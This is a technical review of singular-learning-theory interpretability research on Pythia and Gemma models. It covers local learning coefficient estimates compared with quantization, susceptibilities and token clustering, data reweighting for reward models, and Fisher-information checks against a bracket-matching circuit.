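### Why a low λ should mean fewer bits

Urdshals and colleagues looked for a check that doesn't require the true λ. If a model's parameters can change a lot without hurting its performance, low precision should be enough to store them. The LLC should therefore increase with the number of bits each parameter needs.

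Suppose a computer stores each of d parameters on a grid with spacing h. Rounding can then move the parameters anywhere within a small d-dimensional cube of volume $h^d$. The loss stays within the allowance ε if this cube lies inside the low-loss region, whose volume is about $\varepsilon^\lambda$ when the constant and the logarithm in the volume law are left out. The cube can't fit if its volume is larger than the region's, so the coarsest usable grid has roughly

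$$h^d = \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

If each parameter ranges over an interval of length 1, the grid has about 1/h values, and picking one of them takes $\log_2(1/h)$ bits. Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by d gives the number of bits per parameter:

$$b^* = \log_2\frac{1}{h} = \frac{\lambda}{d}\,\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

For a model with two parameters and ε = 1/256, $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ is 8. If the loss constrains both parameters in the ordinary way, λ is 1 and the model needs 8 bits, or 4 per parameter. If one parameter is free, λ is 1/2 and the total is 4 bits. In a more redundant model with λ = 1/4, the total is 2 bits.

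The argument compares volumes, but whether the cube fits also depends on the shape of the region. In the second case, the constrained parameter needs 4 bits and the free one needs none, so a code that can give each parameter its own precision uses 4 bits in total. A grid with the same spacing for both has to be fine enough for the constrained parameter, so it uses 4 bits for each, or 8 in total, as if there were no redundancy. Urdshals and colleagues present this part of their theory as less formal than the rest, and their experiments use the same spacing for every parameter.

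### Quantizing the Pythia models

Storing parameters on a coarse grid is called quantization. The researchers chose an even number $n_q$ and a range from −m to m, and set the spacing to

$$\Delta = \frac{m}{n_q/2 - 1}$$

They moved any weight outside the range to the nearest end of the range and rounded every weight to the nearest grid value. With $n_q$ = 16 and m = 0.7, for example, the spacing is 0.1. A weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2, a weight of 1.3 becomes 0.7, and each weight takes 4 bits to store. For each $n_q$, they searched for the m that gave the quantized model the lowest loss.

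The critical $n_q$ is the smallest value that raises the loss by no more than ε. Urdshals and colleagues set ε to 0.5 nats because the loss curves bent sharply at about that point, and other tolerances gave curves of similar shape. An increase of 0.5 nats is substantial because it typically lowers the probability of the correct token by about 40%. It is also far from the small-ε limit where the volume law holds.

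The critical $n_q$ rose with the LLC estimate during training, and the relationship was nearly linear over part of each model's training (R² of at least 0.98). The researchers took this as an independent sign that the estimates capture something real about the complexity of models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

The fits leave out many checkpoints. The study stops at step 90,000 because the original training runs seemed unstable after that. It starts at step 2,000, so it misses the period when Pythia's first induction heads form. The quantization program also failed at step 90,000 for Pythia-14M and Pythia-70M. From the remaining checkpoints, the researchers fitted lines only to ranges where the relationship looked linear, and they give no rule for choosing these ranges. An R² of 0.98 is therefore weaker evidence of a linear relationship than it would be if the fits included all the checkpoints.

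The theory also predicts a linear relationship with $\log_2 n_q$, the number of bits. Urdshals and colleagues describe the relationship as linear in bits in their introduction but linear in $n_q$ in their results. Both could look linear over a short range.

### Other ways of compressing the models

| Method | What the researchers did | Relation to the LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler quantization | Set m to the largest weight | Critical $n_q$ rises, but the linear fits are worse |
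| Factorization | Replaced matrices in selected layers by products of smaller ones | Compressibility mostly falls as the estimate rises; levels off late in Pythia-6.9B |
| Relative noise | Added noise in proportion to each weight | Tolerable noise mostly falls, as expected |
| Absolute noise | Added noise of the same size to every weight | No simple relation |
| Pruning | Removed random heads, then retrained for 1,000 steps | Curves too irregular to compare |

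Factorization and relative noise support the main result, because they damage the model differently from rounding. Absolute noise fits less well, even though it most resembles what the sampler does and might be expected to agree best. Urdshals and colleagues suspect that changes in weight size during training complicate the comparison. Their adaptive sampler also scales its noise differently for each weight, which may be part of the reason.

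### The size of the numbers

Urdshals and colleagues list several problems with their estimates. The theorems guaranteeing SGLD's accuracy require conditions that some neural networks don't meet. The estimates also depend on the inverse temperature β for reasons that nobody fully understands, and sampling was unstable in their experiments when they set β to Watanabe's value of 1/log n. They therefore compare checkpoints only within a single model, at the same settings, and assume that the effect of β does not distort those comparisons.

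They also consider the values unrealistic. The estimates are in the hundreds for models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At λ = 300 and ε = 0.5, the formula for $b^*$ gives Pythia-6.9B about 0.00000004 bits per parameter, but any usable grid needs more than one. The constants omitted from the derivation could shift this figure, but they would not explain why modest changes in the estimate accompany visible changes in $n_q$. The experiment therefore supports a correlation between the estimate and $n_q$ but does not confirm the equation.

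Their own theorem about data compression leads to a similar mismatch. It says that the main term in the length of a model's description is λ log n, where n is the number of training sequences. Pythia trained on about 146 million sequences, so λ = 300 would give a length of roughly one kilobyte. That is too short even to record how often each of the model's 50,000 or so tokens occurs. The theorem omits a constant that may be large, but a true λ in the hundreds is hard to believe for a language model.

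### How much a shared trend could explain

Both the LLC estimate and the critical $n_q$ rise during training, and any two quantities that rise steadily will be correlated. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that plotting the critical $n_q$ against the training step gives curves similar to those from plotting it against the LLC estimate, which they expected because the estimate increases with training steps. The step number, which contains no information about the loss landscape, might therefore predict compressibility about as well as the estimate does.

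A high R² can't rule this out. Suppose two quantities follow the same trend, and each fluctuates around it independently, with 1% of the trend's variance. Their R² is then 0.98, even though a checkpoint that is above the trend on one quantity is no more likely than any other to be above it on the other.

The exceptions to the trend are more informative, but they conflict. In Pythia-6.9B, the LLC estimate kept rising late in training while compressibility under factorization levelled off, so the estimate followed the step number more closely than it followed compressibility. At step 90,000 of Pythia-14M, the estimate was extremely large and the quantization program failed. A smooth trend would not make both go wrong at the same checkpoint, but one checkpoint from a training run that may have been unstable is weak evidence.

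A better test would compare changes between neighbouring checkpoints, or compare several training runs at the same step. If the run with the higher estimate at that step also needed more bits, training time could not explain the relationship. Ji and colleagues compared changes in curvature and ablation effects between neighbouring checkpoints of Pythia-1B, and even then found that much of the agreement came from a trend shared across the model.

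### From the whole model to one component

Agreement for the whole model would not validate the refined LLC of a single head. Quantization changes every weight at once, and the components' values do not add up to the model's value. An estimator could be badly wrong about which heads have high values and still track the model's overall increase.

Urdshals and colleagues tested only whole-model estimates, but researchers could run the same kind of check on components. They could quantize only one head or MLP layer and compare its critical $n_q$ with its refined LLC. Doing this for many components at a single checkpoint would also remove training time as an explanation, though heads and MLP layers would need separate comparisons because they differ so much in size. The loss tolerance would need to be far below 0.5 nats, since removing a single head often raises the loss by less than that.

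## Susceptibilities from three million to twenty-seven billion parameters

The refined LLC of a head on computer code indicates how tightly the loss on code constrains that head's parameters. A susceptibility is the rate at which such a quantity would change if code made up a slightly larger share of the training data. The term comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility describes how a material's magnetisation responds to a small external field. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) brought the idea to neural networks in *Structural Inference*, using a transformer with three million parameters. By September 2026 researchers had computed susceptibilities for a nine-billion-parameter model and used the results to train a 27-billion-parameter model, but by then they were measuring a different quantity.

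### From a change in the data to a covariance

Let q be the distribution of the training text and q′ some other distribution, such as code. A mixture in which q′ has the share h is

$$q_h = (1-h)\,q + h\,q'$$

The loss on this mixture is $L(w) + h\,\Delta L(w)$, where $L(w)$ is the loss on the training text and $\Delta L(w)$ is the loss on q′ minus the loss on q. Sampling around a trained model weights each parameter setting $w$ by $e^{-n\beta L(w)}$, which favours settings with a low loss. Changing the mixture therefore multiplies the probability of each setting by $e^{-n\beta h\,\Delta L(w)}$, apart from a constant that keeps the probabilities summing to one.

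Now choose an observable φ, which can be any quantity that depends on the parameters. Write $\langle\cdot\rangle$ for an average over settings sampled with the original mixture. The average of φ under the new mixture is

$$\langle\phi\rangle_h = \frac{\langle\phi\,e^{-n\beta h\,\Delta L}\rangle}{\langle e^{-n\beta h\,\Delta L}\rangle}$$

At h = 0 both exponentials equal 1. The numerator changes there at the rate $-n\beta\langle\phi\,\Delta L\rangle$ and the denominator at the rate $-n\beta\langle\Delta L\rangle$, so the quotient rule gives

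$$\frac{d}{dh}\langle\phi\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0} = -n\beta\Big(\langle\phi\,\Delta L\rangle - \langle\phi\rangle\langle\Delta L\rangle\Big)$$

The expression in brackets is the covariance of φ and ΔL. Baker and colleagues define the susceptibility χ as this derivative divided by nβ, which leaves

$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, \Delta L)$$

Researchers can predict the response to new data without training or sampling on it. They run SGLD once around the trained parameters, record φ and the losses on all the texts of interest at each draw, and then compute the covariances.

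Suppose the sampler has returned four settings with nβ = 30, and q′ is code.

| Sampled setting | φ | ΔL | Product of the deviations from the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.0045 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.30 | −0.0005 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.20 | −0.0005 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.0045 |
| Mean | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.0020 |

The covariance is 0.002, so χ = −0.002. If code gets a share of 0.01, the average of φ should change by 30 × 0.01 × (−0.002), or −0.0006. Reweighting the four settings directly gives the same change, from 0.0300 to 0.0294. The average falls because settings that do badly on code become less likely, and those settings tend to have a high φ. The prediction fails for a large change. At h = 0.5 it gives an average of zero, while direct reweighting gives about 0.008.

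### One vector for each token

For a component C, Baker and colleagues define φ as the rise in training loss when only C's parameters move away from their trained values. The average of φ, multiplied by nβ, is the component's refined LLC estimate, so the susceptibility is roughly the rate at which the refined LLC would change as the data changed.

They also reduce q′ to a single token y in a context x. If $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that one prediction, then

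$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy} - L\big)$$

The susceptibility for a whole text is the average of these values over its tokens. Each component gives one value per token, so a model with sixteen heads assigns every token in its context a vector of sixteen numbers. Two tokens have similar vectors if their predictions respond similarly when each head is disturbed.

Baker and colleagues interpret the sign of a susceptibility after subtracting the head's average over all tokens. A negative value means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make the token less likely, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. They call this expression. A positive value, which they call suppression, suggests that the head makes the token less likely, perhaps by favouring another continuation. Interventions have not confirmed these interpretations. The values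 had very little correlation with the change in a token's loss after ablation, which Baker and colleagues take as evidence that susceptibilities contain new information, but which also means that ablation cannot be used to validate them.

The estimator averages φ over chains that vary one component, but it averages the loss on the token over chains that vary the whole model. This difference adds a term to each head's value that depends on the token in nearly the same way for every head, which may partly explain why the heads' values are so similar.

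Physicists use tables of covariances in this way to find structure they cannot see directly. In *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, Elliott and Murfet (2026) simulate a magnet as a grid of 20 × 20 spins that tend to align with their neighbours, with a wall separating two of its three regions. The covariance between a single spin and the total spin of its own region was between 25 and 41. With the region across the wall, it was at most about 1, so the covariances alone showed where the wall was. In a similar simulation with two halves, the contrast depended on temperature. At the most favourable temperature, a spin's covariance with its own half was more than 25 times its covariance with the other half, but near the critical temperature the two were almost equal, although the wall had not moved.

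The sampler's nβ is the counterpart of temperature in a neural network. Baker and colleagues set it to 30 in their small transformer. Gordon and colleagues set it to 3 for Pythia models of up to 160 million parameters and to 10 for two larger ones. If structure in networks is also easier to detect at some values of nβ than at others, a weaker pattern in a larger model could come from the choice of nβ.

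### Recovering the induction circuit

Baker and colleagues tested the method on the two-layer transformer whose heads Wang and colleagues had classified with the help of ablations. They computed vectors for 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets, which included code, patents, emails and court opinions. Then, for each layer separately, they used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the vectors varied most.

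| Direction | Share of variance, layer 0 | Share of variance, layer 1 | What it distinguishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3% | 99.1% | Ends of words from starts of words, in the same way for all heads |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.4% | Repeated sequences from ends of words; the induction circuit from other heads |
| 3 | 0.7% | 0.1% | Closing brackets, less clearly |

Along the second direction, the two induction heads, the two previous-token heads and the current-token head had positive values, and the other eleven heads had negative ones. The same happened in all four training runs examined, even though different heads form the circuit in different runs. The third direction was a rougher match, as three of the five heads with positive values were known to help with brackets.

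The agreement on the induction circuit is impressive, because nothing in the calculation identifies which heads attend to earlier tokens. However, the standard description of the circuit has no current-token head, and Baker and colleagues included one because earlier work on this model had. They also knew which heads to look for. Without that knowledge, they would have had to recognise a circuit in a direction that accounts for less than 2% of the variance. They don't expect principal component analysis to be enough in larger models, which respond to more complex patterns.

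They expected no major obstacle to running the sampler itself on models of up to ten billion parameters. Computing susceptibilities for all 384 heads at one checkpoint cost about $2,000 for Pythia-410M and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B. At that price, about fifty checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B would cost $250,000.

### A structure for counting spaces

*Embryology of a Language Model* follows the vectors of the same small transformer through training. The researchers plotted the vectors with UMAP, which places points in two or three dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. UMAP can distort larger distances, so they also tracked the average vector for each of eight kinds of token, such as word endings, numbers and repeated sequences.

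At step 900, the end of stage LM1, the cloud was long and thin, and the kinds of token were mixed together. By step 17,500 it had thickened, with repeated sequences on one side and word endings on the other. Most of this change came after step 9,000. Between those two checkpoints, the second direction's share of the variance among repeated tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. The prefix-matching scores of the two induction heads rose in the same period, so susceptibilities and attention patterns give the same timing for the circuit's formation.

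The drawings also showed a group of spaces, line breaks and similar tokens that earlier studies of this model had missed. The group had separated from the rest of the cloud by step 9,000. By the end of training it formed a fin, with tokens ordered along it, on average, by how many spacing tokens came before them. Some tokens at the edge followed hundreds of other spacing tokens. The researchers concluded that the model has some mechanism for counting spaces, possibly spread over many heads, but did not determine how it works.

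All four training runs produced similar clouds, but the fin may depend on the tokenizer. This model often receives an indentation as a row of single spaces. Pythia's tokenizer has separate tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces, as Gordon and colleagues note, so Pythia models have much less need to count spaces. A language model could therefore lack the fin for a reason unrelated to its size.

### Reweighting the training data

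Susceptibilities predict how a change in the data alters the observables. *Patterning* turns the calculation around and asks which change in the data would produce a desired change in the observables. Put the susceptibilities in a matrix χ with one row per observable and one column per piece of data. A small change dh in the weights of the data then changes the observables by $d\mu = \chi\,dh$, leaving out a constant factor. The smallest change in the data that achieves a target dμ is

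$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu$$

where $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has more columns than rows. Patterning is the researchers' name for retraining a model on data weighted in this way.

They first targeted the induction circuit in the three-million-parameter transformer. Here the formula amounts to reweighting tokens by their position along the second direction in Baker and colleagues' analysis. The researchers multiplied the training loss on tokens far towards the induction side of that direction by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models with each factor. With a factor of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With factors of 2 and 4, they formed sooner and had higher prefix-matching scores. Models trained normally had one or two induction heads, and those trained with a factor of 4 often had three.

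This is causal evidence that the chosen tokens drive the formation of the circuit, but weaker evidence that susceptibilities are needed to find those tokens. They are largely repetitions of earlier text, so a researcher who searched for repeated pairs of tokens might have got a similar result.

In a second experiment, which has no such obvious shortcut, small transformers learned to tell whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training data left out every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, so a model could get everything right either by checking the nesting or by just counting each kind of bracket. Testing a model on the left-out strings shows which rule it learned, because only a model that checks nesting rejects them.

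The researchers measured how each training string affected the LLC of models that had learned either rule. Strings that raise the LLC of one solution should make a Bayesian learner prefer the other. Strings that are nearly nested but end with an extra pair of closing brackets raised the LLC of the nesting solution, so the researchers added more of them to the training data and trained 100 new models. All 100 learned to count, and their accuracy on the left-out strings averaged 0.4%, compared with 31% for models trained on the original data. Adding strings with almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets instead raised the average to 49.7%.

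The theory predicted both directions correctly but was wrong about the mechanism in the second case. It predicted that the added strings would raise the LLC of the counting solution, but they lowered the LLC of every model, with the largest drop in models that check nesting. The researchers suspect that the data changed too much for an approximation that holds only for small changes.

### 510 clusters in Pythia-14M

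Researchers already had the brackets and the repeated sequences in mind, whereas Gordon and colleagues looked for patterns without specifying them beforehand. They used 32 components of Pythia-14M to compute vectors for 780,000 tokens in context, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of the Pile. They subtracted the average from each token's vector to remove the variation that all components share. They then linked every token to its 45 nearest neighbours, with stronger links for closer ones.

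In the resulting network, a cluster is a set of tokens with strong links to each other and weak links to the rest. The measure of this is conductance. For a set S that holds less than half of all the link weight,

$$\text{conductance}(S) = \frac{\text{weight of the links that leave } S}{\text{sum of the link weights of all members of } S}$$

If the links of a set's members have a total weight of 200 and the links that lead outside the set have a total weight of 50, the conductance is 0.25. For a small set of tokens picked at random, nearly every link leads outside and the conductance is close to 1. A program started from random tokens, searched around each for a set with low conductance, removed what it found and started again, returning 510 clusters in total.

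A language model labeled the clusters, and the researchers checked the labels. In most of the 30 randomly selected clusters that they read closely, a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens. Some clusters separate different uses of the same token. For example, asterisks for multiplication and asterisks for emphasis are in different clusters, as are opening brackets after function names and opening brackets in lists of options. Other clusters combine different tokens that are used in the same way, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject.

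To test whether the loss landscape mattered, Gordon and colleagues replaced the SGLD samples with random noise around the trained parameters. The program found only 288 clusters, which were smaller on average, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate groups. Susceptibilities therefore depend on more than how the network responds to random changes in its parameters.

They also compared the clusters with features that sparse autoencoders had found in a model's activations. A feature matched a cluster if, in at least 80% of the examples, it was unusually active at the cluster's tokens compared with other positions in the same text. By this test, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a match. The matching features were rarely active in other clusters, mostly less than 5% of the time.

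Autoencoders use activations and susceptibilities use changes to the parameters, so the overlap between their results is some evidence that the patterns are not artifacts of either method. The autoencoder features came from Pythia-70M because no autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M, so this is also a loose comparison between two model sizes. But some matches are easy to get. A cluster of only opening brackets needs just one feature for opening brackets, and three layers with 32,768 features each offer many candidates. Gordon and colleagues did not report how many clusters would match a feature if they had grouped the tokens by a simpler rule, such as token identity.

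### The same clusters in larger models

Gordon and colleagues then computed vectors for the same tokens in five larger Pythia models. They built a new network of neighbours from each model's vectors and measured the conductance of the 510 original clusters in that network. The clusters had conductances well below 1 in all five models, the largest of which has 1.4 billion parameters. So tokens that were neighbours in Pythia-14M tended to remain neighbours in a model a hundred times its size.

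The vectors of two models cannot be compared directly, because they have different numbers of entries and the heads do not correspond. The test avoids this by comparing only which tokens lie close together in each model. It therefore does not show whether similar heads respond to a cluster in both models, or whether those heads work the same way.

The researchers' own theory makes this limit clearer. They describe the text as a combination of patterns, called modes, which they define through a singular value decomposition of the probabilities of each continuation after each context. The vector of a token is then

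$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta} - \bar\chi$$

The coefficients $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ measure how much each pair of patterns accounts for y following x, and depend only on the text. The vectors $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ measure how strongly each component responds to a pair of patterns, and depend on the model, while $\bar\chi$ is the same for all tokens. Two tokens that follow their contexts for the same reasons have nearly the same coefficients, so their susceptibility vectors should be close in any model. These vectors differ from those of other tokens if the model responds to the pattern at all. A cluster could therefore persist in Pythia-1.4B even if functions were distributed among its heads in a completely different way.

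Random sets of tokens are also a weak baseline, because all occurrences of the word "will" probably lie closer together than random tokens in any competent language model. Gordon and colleagues could have run a stricter test by comparing the clusters with sets of tokens that merely look alike.

Above all, the test starts from patterns in the small model and asks whether they persist. It cannot detect a pattern that only the larger model has. To look for those, Gordon and colleagues repeated the whole clustering in each model:

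| Model | Clusters | Components in each vector |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 510 | 32 |
| Pythia-31M | 358 | 56 |
| Pythia-70M | 254 | 56 |
| Pythia-160M | 311 | 158 |
| Pythia-410M | 241 | 410 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 249 | 410 |

Almost all the clusters in the larger models had a recognisable theme, but most of the themes had already appeared in Pythia-14M. The theory suggests that a larger model should have more clusters, because it predicts text better and so should distinguish patterns that the smallest one confuses. Yet Pythia-1.4B had half as many clusters as Pythia-14M. It seems unlikely to respond to half as many patterns, so the count probably reflects the method's performance more than the model's structure.

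Gordon and colleagues suggest several causes. Sampling is harder with more parameters, distances between long vectors are noisier, and a model that responds to many patterns at once may blur the boundaries between clusters. The number of draws may also matter. They used four chains of 100 draws for every model, and even if all 400 were independent, a correlation of less than about 0.1 between a component's loss and a token's loss could easily be due to chance. If each of 410 components contributes a little to a prediction, many true correlations could be that weak. Gordon and colleagues propose learning a dictionary of directions from the vectors, as autoencoders do with activations, so that one token can belong to several patterns.

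### Data weights that work at several sizes

The largest application so far concerns reward models, which score a language model's responses so that developers can train it to give better ones. They learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or a program has marked one as better. If the model gives the two responses the scores $r^+$ and $r^-$, the probability it assigns to the marked preference is

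$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r^+-r^-)}}$$

Reward models tend to favour long and heavily formatted responses. *Patterning in Practice*, which Wang, Donoway and Murfet published in September 2026, describes an attempt to reduce this bias in a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, Google's nine-billion-parameter model. They used RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents the same answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. The correct answer is more elaborate than the wrong one on the Easy split, equally elaborate on the Normal split, and less elaborate on the Hard split. A model that favours elaborate answers therefore does well on Easy and badly on Hard.

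The observables were the model's losses on these three splits. For each of 74,508 training pairs, the researchers estimated how a higher weight would change each loss, and they set a target that raised the Easy loss and lowered the Hard loss. Pair j then received the weight

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^{\dagger} d\mu)_j$$

where α sets the strength of the intervention. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs the researchers swapped the better and the worse response. They retrained the model from the same starting point with these weights.

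Accuracy on the Hard split rose 14.2 percentage points, from 42.4% to 56.6%, but accuracy on the Easy split fell 14.0 points, so the overall score hardly changed. The model had come to rely less on style without becoming a better judge overall. Hard accuracy rose by 36 points on chat questions but by only 0.3 points on code questions.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet next trained three other models using the weights they had computed on the 9-billion-parameter model, without estimating new susceptibilities. The table shows the results in percentage points, averaged over five training runs. The researchers did not use the RewardBench 2 benchmark to define the target, but they did consult it when choosing the settings.

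| Model | Hard accuracy before and after | Change on Hard | Change on Easy | Change on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.5 → 57.6 | +16.0 | −17.7 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B (source of the weights) | 42.4 → 56.6 | +14.2 | −14.0 | −1.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 44.3 → 57.9 | +13.6 | −16.0 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.6 → 49.4 | +2.8 | −2.1 | −0.6 |

Within the Gemma family, the weights worked about as well on a model three times larger and on one less than a quarter of the size. On Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with a different architecture, the gain was much smaller and less than twice its standard error of 1.6 points. Another set of weights, based on 15 losses that also distinguished subjects such as mathematics and safety, showed the same pattern. These weights raised Hard accuracy by 8.3, 10.2 and 6.7 points in the three Gemma models, in order of size, and by 1.9 points in Llama.

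This transfer is useful because a developer who can reuse the weights doesn't have to repeat the susceptibility estimates, which took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs. The weights also reflect more than a preference for short answers. Their correlation with the difference in length between the two responses was only −0.23, and weights based on length alone had a much larger loss on RewardBench 2.

But the result concerns data more than internal structure. In the three-million-parameter transformer, the observables belonged to single heads, and the researchers changed the data to strengthen a known circuit. In the reward models, the observables were losses on a benchmark. Every reward model has a loss on the Hard split regardless of its internal structure, so the weights can transfer even if no head in one model has a counterpart in another. They could work at three sizes simply because the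 same training pairs lead all three models to favour long answers. The researchers suggest that the weights capture something about the data. The poor result on Llama suggests that the weights also depend on the model or its training, but the experiment does not show how. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* also uses only losses on datasets as observables.

The changes were also too large for the derivation to apply. Wang, Donoway and Murfet calculate that the shifts they aimed for were about as large as the losses themselves. For shifts of that size, the covariances can be used to choose the direction in which to change the data, but measuring how far the model moves requires retraining it.

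The weights can still be traced to individual examples, which helped the researchers explain a side effect, a 44.1-point drop in accuracy on easy questions that touch on safety but deserve an answer. They found that the method had lowered the weights of 2,112 training pairs in which the worse response was a short refusal and the better one a much longer answer. When they reset those weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank to 13.3 points and the gain on the Hard split remained.

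Researchers could test internal structure by combining the two kinds of experiment. They would compute susceptibilities for the heads of a small Pythia model, choose weights for the training text that make a particular circuit form earlier, and train a larger Pythia model on the same weighted text. The multigram circuit for nested brackets, or the heads that form late and support few-shot learning, would make a harder test than induction heads, because it is less obvious which text produces them. Induction heads would be a poor choice because extra repetition probably encourages them in any transformer.

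## Comparing the measures with an independently identified circuit in a one-billion-parameter model

In the three-million-parameter transformer, researchers could compare a head's refined LLC with what they already knew about the head. Ji and colleagues published the first such comparison in a pretrained language model, Pythia-1B, in November 2026. They used interventions to find a circuit that matches brackets, without using the loss landscape. They then measured the landscape around all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints. If the two methods agree, the components whose removal does the most damage should also have the parameters that can change least without raising the loss, and both properties should change at the same points in training.

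### Matching brackets

The main task uses strings of nested brackets of four types. After "( [ ] {", the next closing bracket must be "}", because "{" is the most recent bracket still open. A list of the open brackets, called a stack, is enough to determine the correct closing bracket. Each opening bracket is added to the end of the list, and each closing bracket must match the last entry, which is then deleted. The researchers can compute the exact contents of the stack at every position and then look for them inside the network.

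Pythia-1B learned this skill only partially. Ji and colleagues tested the fully trained model at positions where the string continues with a closing bracket. Its top prediction was the correct bracket at 59.5% of these positions, an opening bracket at 31.0%, and a wrong closing bracket at 6.0%. An opening bracket would have been legal at 89% of the positions, so many of the errors were reasonable continuations. Among the four closing brackets alone, the model ranked the correct one first 86.0% of the time. The researchers therefore also measured the contrast, which is the logit of the correct closing bracket minus that of a randomly chosen wrong one.

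### A circuit of 26 components

To find candidates for the circuit, the researchers zeroed each component in turn. They also started from an ablated model and restored components until 80% of the contrast returned. Attention patterns, path patching and probes then suggested what each candidate does. A probe is a linear formula fitted to read a variable, such as the nesting depth, from the residual stream. The resulting circuit has five stages (layers counted from zero):

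| Stage | Components |
|---|---|
| Encode the current bracket | MLP and all eight heads of layer 0 |
| Update the stack | MLPs of layers 1 to 5, three heads in layers 1 and 2 |
| Read the type of the last open bracket | Five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 |
| Turn that type into a closing bracket | MLP of layer 11 |
| Shape the final prediction | MLPs of layers 13 to 15 |

The strongest evidence for this account is a test on new strings. Ji and colleagues used one set of strings to fit a 24-dimensional subspace that encodes which bracket type occupies each of six places in the stack. When they removed that subspace from the outputs of the eight components that update the stack, accuracy on other strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Accuracy stayed between 58.4% and 62.6% when they removed random subspaces of the same size, so the drop came from the information in the fitted subspace, not from the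 amount of output removed.

The account is incomplete, though. When the researchers reduced the outputs of 24 components to the variables they had named, the model kept only 76.3% of its contrast. The components' contributions to the task also change during training. In a version of the task with two bracket types, removing head 7:4 lowered the contrast at step 1,000 but raised it at step 32,000, while head 7:2 still helped at the end. The comparison with the loss landscape, however, uses the same list of 26 components throughout.

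### Fisher information

To measure the landscape, the researchers change one component's parameters by u and compare the model's predictions before and after. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. For small changes, its average over the scored positions is close to a parabola:

$$K_c(u) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta^*}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_{\theta(u)}(\cdot|x)\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,u^\top F_c\,u$$

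Here $p_{\theta^*}$ denotes the checkpoint's predictions and $p_{\theta(u)}$ the predictions after the change. The matrix $F_c$ is the component's Fisher information, which measures how steeply the predictions change in each parameter direction. It is zero in any direction that leaves the outputs unchanged.

Suppose a model chooses between two brackets and assigns the first a probability p. The difference between their logits is wx, where w is a weight and x is its input. The Fisher information of w is then x²p(1 − p). With x = 1 and p = 0.5, it is 0.25, so changing w by 0.2 changes the predictions by about ½ × 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.005 nats. If the model instead assigns the first bracket a probability of 0.99, the same change in w changes the predictions by only about 0.0002 nats. Doubling x quadruples the Fisher information. A weight's Fisher information therefore depends on factors outside the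 weight itself, namely the input it receives from earlier layers and the confidence of the prediction.

Ji and colleagues compare the altered model's predictions with the checkpoint's own predictions, not with the correct brackets. This makes every checkpoint an exact minimum of K, even during training, and so avoids the slopes that distort ordinary LLC estimates. But it also means the measurements show how firmly a component's parameters fix the model's predictions, whether or not those predictions are right.

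We can expect Fisher information and ablation effects to agree because changing a component's parameters and ablating it both affect the rest of the network only through the component's output. If later layers come to depend more on that output, both effects grow, but the number of constrained directions need not. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose prediction is sθ, with θ = 1 and noise of variance 1. The data constrain one direction, so λ is 1/2 for any nonzero s, but the effect of zeroing θ is s²/2, which can be arbitrarily large or small.

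### Where the standard sampler's draws end up

The LLC describes a small neighbourhood of the trained parameters. SGLD, as used for example in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), relies on the pull of strength γ to keep its draws there and has no boundary. Ji and colleagues tested whether the pull keeps the draws close enough. They defined a region where the model's predictions barely change: the KL divergence is at most 0.02 nats, the loss changes by at most 0.1 nats, accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, and no weight matrix moves by more than half the typical size of its weights.

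They then used Timaeus's software library to run plain SGLD on five components and on the whole model, at four checkpoints each. They ran two chains in every case, for 48 chains per setting.

| Setting | Typical move, relative to the weights | Chains ending inside the region | Whole model's loss on closing brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sampling | 0 | | 1.38 |
| Weak pull, γ up to 0.1, nβ = 1.77 | 4.8 times | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
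| Library settings, γ = 100, nβ = 636, step size 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 times | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| The same, step size 10⁻⁴ | 6.9 times | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| Extreme pull, γ = 10⁶ | 0.08 times | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

The distances come from SGLD's random noise. At a step size of 10⁻⁵, 160 steps of noise move each weight by about 0.04, roughly three times its typical size. With the weak pull, this noise destroyed the model, leaving it with a loss of 10.56, close to the 10.8 that a model would get by giving every token in the vocabulary equal probability.

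With the library settings and small steps, the loss fell below the checkpoint's loss because the gradient term in effect trained the model further on the test strings. Most of the estimates were therefore negative.

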